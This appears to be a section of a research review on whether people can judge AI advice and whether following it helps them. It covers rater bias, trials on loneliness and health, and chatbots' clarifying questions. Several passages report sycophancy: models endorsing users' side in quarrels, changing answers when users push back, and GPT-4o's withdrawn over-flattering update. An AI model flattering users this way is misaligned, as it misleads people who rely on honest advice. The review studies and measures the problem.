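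That model is several generations old, and current ones make fewer such mistakes, but a study of emotional support also found a blind spot with a much newer model. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers measured how much each reply soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, and endorsed the person's own view of who was to blame.

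Both roles made the replies more soothing. The therapist version offered other interpretations more often and endorsed the user's view less, while the friend version did the reverse. Lay raters found the versions about equally helpful. They spotted only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and they wrongly flagged 14% of the replies without one. Endorsing the user's view isn't always a mistake, since the other person is sometimes to blame. The study doesn't show how much harm these endorsements do.

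A smaller study of safety advice had a similar result. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), specialists assessed chatbot answers to questions about abuse that uses technology, such as a partner tracking someone's phone, and judged 22 of them perfect. Lay participants felt no more confident about following those answers than the flawed ones, although with so few answers the study could have missed a modest difference.

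Lay people and specialists agree more often when they compare AI with human advisers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), members of the public and therapists rated AI answers above those written by therapists. Specialists can be impressed by fluent writing too, but their agreement makes it less likely that the public prefers AI answers simply out of ignorance.

The evidence on ethics is similar but thin. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example, then asked people to choose between its advice and his without telling them which was which. Members of the public chose the AI's advice 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and a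 panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only 11 panellists made this choice, so the true figure for experts could be well above or below half.

Meincke and colleagues also describe earlier research by Dillion and colleagues (2025), in which people rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as more trustworthy and more correct than that of a representative sample of Americans, and preferred it to Appiah's. The raters were all lay people, and some of Appiah's columns dated from the period covered by the model's training data, so the model may have been trained on them.

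People don't always prefer AI advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 measures, and thought the AI's advice was more likely to mislead someone who knew little about money. The gap in ratings of overall quality was fairly small, at 0.27 standard deviations. However, in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's. The study suggests they may have mistaken complicated language for good advice, and notes that lawyers tend to hedge and present both sides. People who want a clear answer may rate a lawyer lower for being honest about an uncertain case.

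*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a comparison of advice about medicines, helps to reconcile these results. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged 70 pairs of answers from physicians and ChatGPT. All three preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases, but they agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors. The beginner found errors in 4 of the physicians' answers and 32 of ChatGPT's, while the expert found 12 and 39. A less experienced judge can therefore often pick the better of two answers and still miss mistakes in both. Someone asking a chatbot for advice usually sees only one answer and needs to find the mistakes.

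### What ratings measure and what they miss

Users are the best judges of some qualities of a reply, such as whether it felt kind, made them feel heard or was clear to them. These qualities matter because a patient who feels dismissed may not come back, and people can't act on advice they don't understand.

People tend to rate AI answers highly for empathy and completeness. A systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that patients, clinicians and independent raters all tended to judge AI replies more empathetic than physicians' replies, by about one standard deviation. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients asked about weight-loss surgery and rated the answers on a five-point scale. They gave AI 4.5 for completeness and 4.1 for empathy, compared with 3.4 and 3.2 for physicians.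 Physicians with many patients waiting write short replies, while AI doesn't have that time limit.

Readers can't judge an answer's completeness as they can its empathy, because they can check only whether it covers what they thought to ask. Someone who doesn't know that two medicines interact won't notice when a reply leaves out the interaction. The same happens with advice about quarrels. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the supportive model mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, and a user who is angry with a sister may not notice the omission. Similar shares of people spontaneously described the supportive model (7%) and the opposing model (8%) as fair or objective.

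Style can also influence judgements that seem to be about substance. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral judgements without knowing who had written them, and gave GPT-4's higher ratings than people's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the AI's advantage to its writing style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by matching GPT-4's style to Appiah's, and the panels then had a much weaker preference, or none.

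### How ratings get into the model

Errors in these ratings do more harm when developers train models on them than when people only read them, because training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

Suppose raters compare two replies that are equally good except that one is more agreeable, and choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. The odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A standard reward model will give the agreeable reply a score that is higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more common, while a penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it started. If training runs until it reaches the best balance between score and penalty, then

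new odds of the agreeable reply = old odds × 1.5^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A model that gave the agreeable reply half the time before training would give it 88% of the time afterwards, although raters preferred it only 60% of the time. Real training is messier, since developers often stop earlier and reward other qualities that may pull the other way. But the example shows how a mild bias in the raters can become a much larger one in the model.

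Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that people give higher ratings to replies that support them. The researchers didn't train a model on those ratings, so their conclusion that such training has "likely already shifted" chatbots towards appeasement is an inference. A case at OpenAI comes closer to direct evidence. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was excessively flattering. It later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

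Business incentives can have the same effect without any training on ratings. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received a supportive reply were about 13% more likely to say they would come back. A company that chooses between two versions of a chatbot by counting returning users will tend to choose the more flattering one. Reducing flattery may also lower a chatbot's ratings. Kumar and colleagues' raters thought GPT-5 was slightly less eager to please than GPT-4o, but rated it lower on nearly everything else. The two models differ in many ways, so the reduced flattery may not be the reason.

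Users can't easily correct for the problem by watching for it. Maier and colleagues' participants noticed that the AI agreed with them more than human advisers did, but still rated it more trustworthy. The more agreeable they found an adviser, whether human or AI, the less manipulative they thought it was.

### Sycophancy in real conversations and the attempt to train it out

Laboratory conflicts may not resemble what people ask in practice. Anthropic sampled a million real conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

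This 9% isn't comparable with the 87% that Cheng and colleagues found, because they counted any clear approval of what the user had done, including sensible decisions, while Anthropic counted only excessive agreement. Anthropic's classifier was also a version of Claude, so it may have shared some of the faults it was meant to detect. Anthropic checked a small part of the classifier's work by hand.

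Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back against its answer and 9% of those where they didn't. People pushed back most often about relationships, in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. When a user disputes the first answer and adds details about a partner's faults, Claude still has only one side of the story. Some of the difference in sycophancy may be proper updating, because users sometimes push back with facts that should change the advice.

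Anthropic built these patterns into the invented situations on which it trained newer models. A copy of Claude, rather than lay raters, graded the replies, which removes one way that lay raters' judgements can shape a model. Chi and colleagues' results give some support to this approach, since two AI judges agreed substantially with their clinically trained raters on the behaviour that lay raters often missed.

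To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and the rate also fell on other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout.

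Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models and it didn't train a version without that data. The test conversations came from users who chose to send feedback, and they may not be typical. The company measured only what Claude wrote and didn't follow up with users to learn whether franker advice served them better, or whether they liked it less and went elsewhere. The grader that approved the new replies also had only one side's account of each quarrel.

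## Does following AI advice leave people better off?

Finding that most people who took Claude's advice were happier three months later wouldn't show that the advice had helped. People often ask for advice when life is going badly, and many bad periods end without help. To measure the advice's effect, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

### One person, two possible outcomes

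Statisticians describe this problem with a pair of numbers for each person, called potential outcomes. Take the person with the job offer in another city, and let Y be their satisfaction with life a year from now, on a scale from 0 to 10. Y(1) is the score they would have after receiving a chatbot's advice, and Y(0) is the score they would have without it. The effect of the advice on this person is

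Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody ever sees the same person's score both with and without the advice, just as nobody sees the results of both moving and staying. For someone who consults the chatbot and scores 7, the advice helped if the score without it, Y(0), would have been 6, and did harm if it would have been 8.

Researchers can still find the average effect, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages:

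average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0).

Researchers need only group averages, so they can estimate the average score with advice and the average without it from different people. They toss a coin for each participant to decide who receives advice. The result doesn't depend on anyone's mood, income or family, so the two groups start out alike apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. The average score of the group without advice is then roughly what the advised group would have averaged without it. If people chose for themselves whether to ask, the unhappiest might ask most often, and the advice would look worse than it was.

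An average can hide a great deal, as in this invented case:

| | Without advice, Y(0) | With advice, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| The other half | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

If advice raised half of people's scores from 5 to 6 and lowered the other half's from 6 to 5, it would change everyone's score but have an average effect of zero. Comparing the individual scores wouldn't reveal this either, because about half of each group, with or without the advice, would score 5 and half would score 6. Researchers could detect the two effects only if they had recorded something beforehand that separates the people who gain from the people who lose.

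In a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. However, entrepreneurs whose businesses were already weak did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while strong ones may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they carried out different suggestions, so nobody could have predicted from the chatbot's answers alone who would do worse.

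### The UK trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used random assignment to study advice about people's own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about it. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of nine versions of a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o. In eight versions the model discussed the participant's problem, and these covered every combination of three choices:

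- **Safety:** the model received either minimal safety instructions or fuller ones based on psychological therapies.
- **Actionability:** it gave either specific steps or general advice.
- **Personalisation:** it either saw the participant's background and questionnaire answers or didn't.

This 2×2×2 design is efficient because every advised participant counts towards all three comparisons. In the ninth version, the control, people talked to the chatbot about their hobbies or interests.

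About 95% of the participants answered questions again two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The figure was 77.7% with personalisation and 73.6% without it. The other two choices made no detectable difference. In the control group, where the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed advice. The high rates may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to act on a chatbot's suggestions, or to say that one has.

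People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. An AI judge rated the main recommendation in each chat by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. More than 60% of people followed even the advice that rated high on these measures. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because people didn't seem to become more cautious when a mistake would be more serious. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to serious problems, and few conversations reached the highest level. Some serious advice is also plainly worth following, such as a recommendation to see a doctor about chest pain.

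The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other matters into a single well-being score. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so any average benefit over a chat about hobbies was probably very small. People given personalised advice ended up 0.05 above those given unpersonalised advice, but no better off than the control group.

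Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harm that might not show up in the average. Similar shares of people in each condition, roughly 6% to 8%, moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety or became clearly worse. This makes widespread harm unlikely, but the advice could still have pushed some people into distress while sparing a similar number of others.

Participants who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up than those who ignored it. The advice may not be the cause, because people chose whether to follow it, and someone who is ready to make changes may both take advice and feel better for other reasons. In the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't, which supports this explanation.

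Several features of the trial limit what it can say about AI advice in general:

- Participants reported their own behaviour, and they may have misremembered or tried to please the researchers. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, which recorded real decisions about money, advice had no detectable effect.
- Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether advice was better than no conversation at all.
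- One 20-minute session says little about people who consult a chatbot every week.
- Three weeks is too short for some benefits to appear. A person who takes advice to change careers may not even have had an interview by then.
- The model dates from May 2024, and newer ones may advise better or worse. A filter also replaced the few messages it flagged as harmful before participants saw them, which ordinary users can't count on.

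### Daily conversations and loneliness

A larger experiment addressed two of these limits, because it lasted longer and its control group carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, asked a random group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a report for *Fortune*, puts the number of participants at 12,365, half in each group. The trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, lists January and February 2026 as the planned dates, so participants could use much newer models than GPT-4o.

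The people who had these conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov, they spent less time with friends and family, yet rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs. People's enjoyment of the conversations was therefore a misleading measure of their effects.

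The researchers had published their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, before the trial began, listing the outcomes they would measure. Without such a list, researchers who measure many outcomes can choose to report only those that changed. They wrote in the plan that talking to an AI might help people put their worries into words, or might keep them dwelling on problems and take the place of company. They also wrote that an AI might take the user's side in a quarrel and so reinforce the grievance.

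The plan's simplest comparison uses the equation

Y = α + βT + ε,

where T is 1 for people assigned to the conversations and 0 for the control group, α is the control group's average, and ε covers everything else that differs between people. β is then just the gap between the two averages. It includes people who ignored the instruction. If only half of the assigned group changed their behaviour, and the others were unaffected, the effect on those who did would be 2β.

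A result from so many people can be reliable even when the effect is small. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a 10-point scale, that is a change of 0.12 points.

The experiment also tested personal conversations in general, not advice. The researchers never saw what anyone discussed, so they can't say whether the chatbots gave bad advice, or any advice. The control group had no daily task, and writing about one's troubles every day might lower some people's mood even in a paper diary. The results apply to people who talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and people who choose to may gain or lose more from it.

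In a smaller study, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers had students text another student, talk to a chatbot or keep a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student felt less lonely, although the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The two-week group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising than the one-day group. The evidence on loneliness is moderate. If the longer break had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the two-week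 group resumed using AI.

Most of Zhao and colleagues' participants used AI mainly to get things done, not for company. Some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. This suggests that relying on AI can leave people worse off even when its advice is good. Someone who gets sound advice about a job offer from a chatbot may end up lonelier because they didn't phone a friend to talk it over.

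Trials of AI conversation have had mixed results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of benefits from Flourish, an app designed to build on users' strengths, in a randomised trial at several institutions. Even if the benefits last, a general chatbot may not provide them, because Flourish was built for this purpose.

### Money, careers and health

Good intentions are less likely to bias financial records than questionnaire answers, but a trial of retirement advice would have to last decades. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the decision itself. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven investments, and paid a real bonus based on performance. Participants then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. GPT-4 Turbo had recommended a risky portfolio and GPT-4o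 a cautious one, although both models had the same information.

Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line from 0, the cautious recommendation, to 1, the risky one. The two groups' final portfolios were on average 0.37 apart, or about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. Giving reasons for the recommendation made no detectable difference. The riskier advice raised both expected returns and risk, but there was no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, the return an investor gets for each unit of risk. The model a person consulted therefore affected how much risk they took. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show whether either recommendation was better than none.

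*AI Financial Advice* (2026) examined a newer model, GPT-5.2, and worked out what would happen if people followed its recommendations. They would hold more diversified share funds, reduce their shares as they aged and keep larger savings buffers. This is closer to economists' standard theory of lifetime saving, although the advice also assumed unusually patient people. The results are encouraging, but they assume people follow the advice fully, and Choi and colleagues' participants moved only part of the way towards the advice they received.

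It's sometimes unclear which result of career advice would count as a success. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial, run first with students and then with a national sample, in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers with either a GPT-4o agent or a written journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. A commitment score doesn't measure whether that change was good for them, since it is a loss if the plans were good but could be a gain for a student who had chosen law to please a parent.

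Employment is a clearer outcome, and Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, report a gain. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the people dealing with them know who is in which group, so expectations can't easily affect the result. Chatbot trials are hard to blind because users know whether they are talking to a chatbot. The refugee trial tested a matching system, so its success doesn't show that conversational advice gets people jobs.

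Some of the best health evidence concerns advice to clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, where some clinicians had help from a language model and others didn't. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI, but the odds of failure with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even a trial of this size left it uncertain whether the AI helped, and a trial of advice that prevents one serious mistake in a thousand conversations would need to be far larger.

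### From an average to one answer

A trial can show that a chatbot's advice helps people on average without showing how many people it harms. Suppose that, a year after a trial begins, 60% of the people who consulted a chatbot about their careers are content with their work, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The chatbot could have produced this result by helping 10% of people and harming nobody. It could also have produced it by helping 50% and harming 40%, if everyone who would have been discontented became content and four in five of those who would have been content became discontented.

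The average still gives people a reason to ask the chatbot. Someone who resembles the participants and knows nothing else relevant can reasonably expect a 60% chance of being content if they ask and 50% if they don't. But the average isn't a reason to believe the particular answer they receive, because the trial pooled thousands of different answers, from the chatbot's worst advice to its best. It told some people to resign and others to stay.

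Splitting participants into smaller groups brings the average effect closer to the effect on an individual. For example, the Kenyan entrepreneurs' past performance gave some indication of who was likely to lose. But each split leaves fewer people to compare, and no group matches one person in every way that matters.

People can test advice themselves if they can try it repeatedly. Someone whose chatbot tells them to avoid coffee after noon can toss a coin each morning for eight weeks, follow the advice only on heads, and compare how well they slept after heads and after tails. This estimates the average effect on that person, provided that one day's coffee doesn't affect sleep beyond that night. The method doesn't work for one-off decisions such as moving to another city.

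## How much does good advice depend on knowing the person's circumstances and values?

The chatbot that recommended the job in another city compared salaries, rents and commutes, but it never asked about the person's Sundays with their parents. Someone who can't judge the advice itself can still notice an omission like that. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean asking about a person's circumstances, aims and values before advising them. Lay people could treat elicitation as a sign of quality, but only if advisers who ask give better advice than those who don't.

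### What a question is worth

Suppose many people ask a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city. Moving is worth +10 to the 60% who have no dependants, such as children or frail parents, and −20 to the 40% who do. Declining is worth 0 to everyone. If the chatbot doesn't know who is asking and tells everyone to move, the average result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Without asking, the best advice is therefore to decline, which is worth 0. If the chatbot asks about dependants, it can recommend the move only to people who have none:

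0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The question is worth 6 per person. Most of the people who ask miss a gain of 10 if the answer is "Decline", even though that answer sounds careful.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies this reasoning, which it traces to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961, to AI systems that can question their users:

value of a question = expected result of the best advice after hearing the answer − expected result of the best advice without asking.

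The system subtracts a penalty from the value of each question, because answering takes effort, and asks the question with the highest remaining value. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the system gives its advice.

By this measure, a question has value only if at least one possible answer would change the advice. If people with dependants would gain 2 from moving instead of losing 20, everyone should move, and asking about dependants would only delay the advice.

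### The same reply for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much the safety of a reply depends on who receives it. They put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients. The most vulnerable clients had several problems, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. An AI judge scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

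The replies scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. They scored 5 or 6 for clients with few vulnerabilities. For example, advice to put every spare dollar into paying off a credit card may suit someone with a steady salary but leave a casual worker without money for medicine.

Kempermann and colleagues then tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. They added up to five facts from a client's profile to each question. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to nearly 4, which closed about half the gap. The choice of facts hardly mattered, because ordinary users said they would mention mostly the same facts that professionals considered important. But those users were ranking a list of 14 facts, and someone typing a question to a chatbot has no list to remind them.

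Nobody checked the AI judge against human experts. It may also have marked replies down simply because a profile described someone poor, ill and isolated. So the results are better evidence that the risk rises with vulnerability than of how much it rises.

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared models' replies with and without a ten-fact profile of the user. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios, including one in which an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Replies averaged 2.8 out of 5 without the profile and 4.0 with it. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the score partly measures how well a reply fits the user's situation. The more useful result is that a system that chose which facts to collect raised scores by up to 31.6% with an average of 2.7 questions, compared with an average gain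 of 43.2% from the full profile.

### What people leave out

Patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctors' diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when members of the public describe a medical case to a chatbot. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet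 search or their own knowledge.

| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model with the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who consulted the models. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, while those participants were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

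Missing information explains part of the failure. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. But the largest loss of accuracy came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were poor at picking out the correct ones. Asking better questions would have helped the models but would not have solved that problem.

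The models date from 2024, and participants were acting out symptoms they had read about. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a script could tell them, but may be too frightened to describe it well. Newer models still depend on the facts they receive. In a clinical test described in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models answered 58% to 69% of questions correctly with limited information and 86% to 91% with full information.

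### How often chatbots ask

Chatbots rarely ask for missing information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed details from 250 real requests to a commercial AI assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". They gave the vague versions to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None asked a question in more than 11% of cases, and the larger models had no consistent advantage.

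Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, found similar rates in 16,447 real requests for advice from public chat records. The models asked for clarification in 6.7% to 11.9% of cases, depending on the style of the request. Short, vague requests in which people described their own situation led to the most questions. Long messages with little useful information got a clarifying question in only 8.1% of cases and a direct answer in only 19%, compared with 67% for typical requests. People who write at length about a problem without saying what they need may therefore get neither an answer nor help working out what to ask. The study leaves out health questions, and it can't show that the style of a message caused the difference.

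Models can ask for missing facts when a task calls for it. *PSEBench* (2026) tested them on reports of patient safety incidents and gave them an explicit way to request information. The leading commercial models usually asked one question when a fact was missing. When models don't ask in ordinary chats, it is probably because of a habit of answering at once, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training that rewards direct answers.

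### Does asking improve the advice?

Developers can easily tell a model to ask more questions, but it may ask poor ones. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites MediQ, a 2024 test in which models made worse diagnoses when told to ask follow-up questions. In *PSEBench*, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, asked at least four questions in most cases where a fact was missing, but seldom asked for that fact.

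Goldman's test for a second expert's agreement applies here too. A chatbot's question is evidence that it has noticed missing information only if it asks more often when information is missing than when the request is complete. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. When they instructed it to ask, it asked a question in response to 47% of the vaguest requests and 43% of complete ones, so a user would have learned almost nothing from a question about whether their request was incomplete. After the researchers trained the model to choose useful questions, those rates were 91% and 5%.

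The training also improved the answers. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each final answer matched the details they had removed, deducting points for omissions and unsupported assumptions. On the vaguest requests, training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.67 out of 1, while the instruction alone raised it to 0.50. But the "user" in these tests was a program that always answered a relevant question truthfully. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulated patients named relevant conditions far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard.

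A study with real patients gives better evidence. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, analysed conversations with 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used an AI agent that gathered information about the visit, their symptoms and their medical history, then explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. Others used the same model with minimal instructions. Clinicians who didn't know about the two versions judged the results:

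| | Agent that gathered information | Minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: fits the patient's health situation | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Clinicians: comprehensive preparation | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Patients: felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |

The agent did more than ask questions, so the study can't show that the questions alone made the difference. Most of the 5,960 people randomised never began a conversation, and the researchers did not measure anyone's health.

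The clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues tested only for a correlation of at least moderate strength, so there may be a weak one. Still, how well prepared a patient felt did not reliably predict what a clinician would think of the conversation.

People like it when a chatbot asks about their circumstances. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with an ordinary chatbot and with one trained to ask for context. Without knowing which was which, participants rated the one that asked as more helpful, relevant and tailored to them. The study measured these impressions but not whether the information was right. If developers train models on such ratings, they may reward questions that make a chatbot seem attentive but have no effect on its advice.

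To a lay person, a chatbot's question about their situation is therefore modest evidence that its advice is good. The evidence is stronger when the advice clearly depends on the answer, as when the chatbot says it would have recommended the move if the user had no children. Even then, the advice may not help, since personalised advice left people in the UK trial no better off than a chat about hobbies.

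### When the answers mislead

A chatbot can use what it learns about someone to flatter them. Anthropic found that Claude was more likely to become sycophantic when users supplied "a flood of one-sided detail". Someone angry with their sister will happily answer ten questions about her behaviour, and each answer gives the chatbot another reason to agree. Asking how the sister would describe the quarrel could change the advice more than all ten. A chatbot that remembers a user's politics could similarly favour the user's side in a public dispute.

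A person's sincere answers can also mislead. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians. In borderline cases, adding that family or friends had played down the symptoms raised the odds that the tool would change its recommendation (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). Most changes were towards less urgent care. A relative's opinion may be informative, but a worried patient may repeat it because it is reassuring.

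The job example shows how quickly errors reduce the value of a question. Suppose each person gives the wrong answer with probability e. The chatbot then tells some people without dependants to stay, which loses 0.6 × e × 10, and some people with dependants to move, which loses 0.4 × e × 20. The value of asking becomes

6 − 6e − 8e = 6 − 14e.

If one person in five answers wrongly, the question's value falls from 6 to 3.2, and if three in seven do, it falls to zero. People rarely make mistakes about how many children they have, but they may easily misjudge how much they would miss their friends.

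### Decisions that fit the patient's values

The best medical choice often depends on what the patient cares about. A man with early prostate cancer, for instance, may have to choose between surgery that could leave him incontinent and monitoring that could let the cancer grow. If he chooses monitoring and the cancer spreads, he may still have made a good decision. Researchers who study such choices judge decisions by whether they are informed and fit the patient's values, which they can assess without waiting for the outcome.

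Patient decision aids are pamphlets, videos and websites that help people make decisions about health treatment or screening. They set out the options with their benefits and harms and help people think about which features matter most to them, according to *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 209 randomised trials, with 107,698 participants in total, that compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

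| Outcome | With a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No detectable difference | 22 |

If 40% of patients would make an informed choice that fitted their values under usual care, multiplying that share by 1.75 would raise it to 70%. Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in this result, partly because few of the trials measured it. An aid that asks patients what matters to them may also encourage them to choose consistently with what they have just said, even if they would answer differently a month later. According to NZ Doctor's summary of the review, no trial measured health outcomes linked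 to patients' preferences, so the trials can't show, for example, whether men who chose monitoring to avoid incontinence did avoid it.

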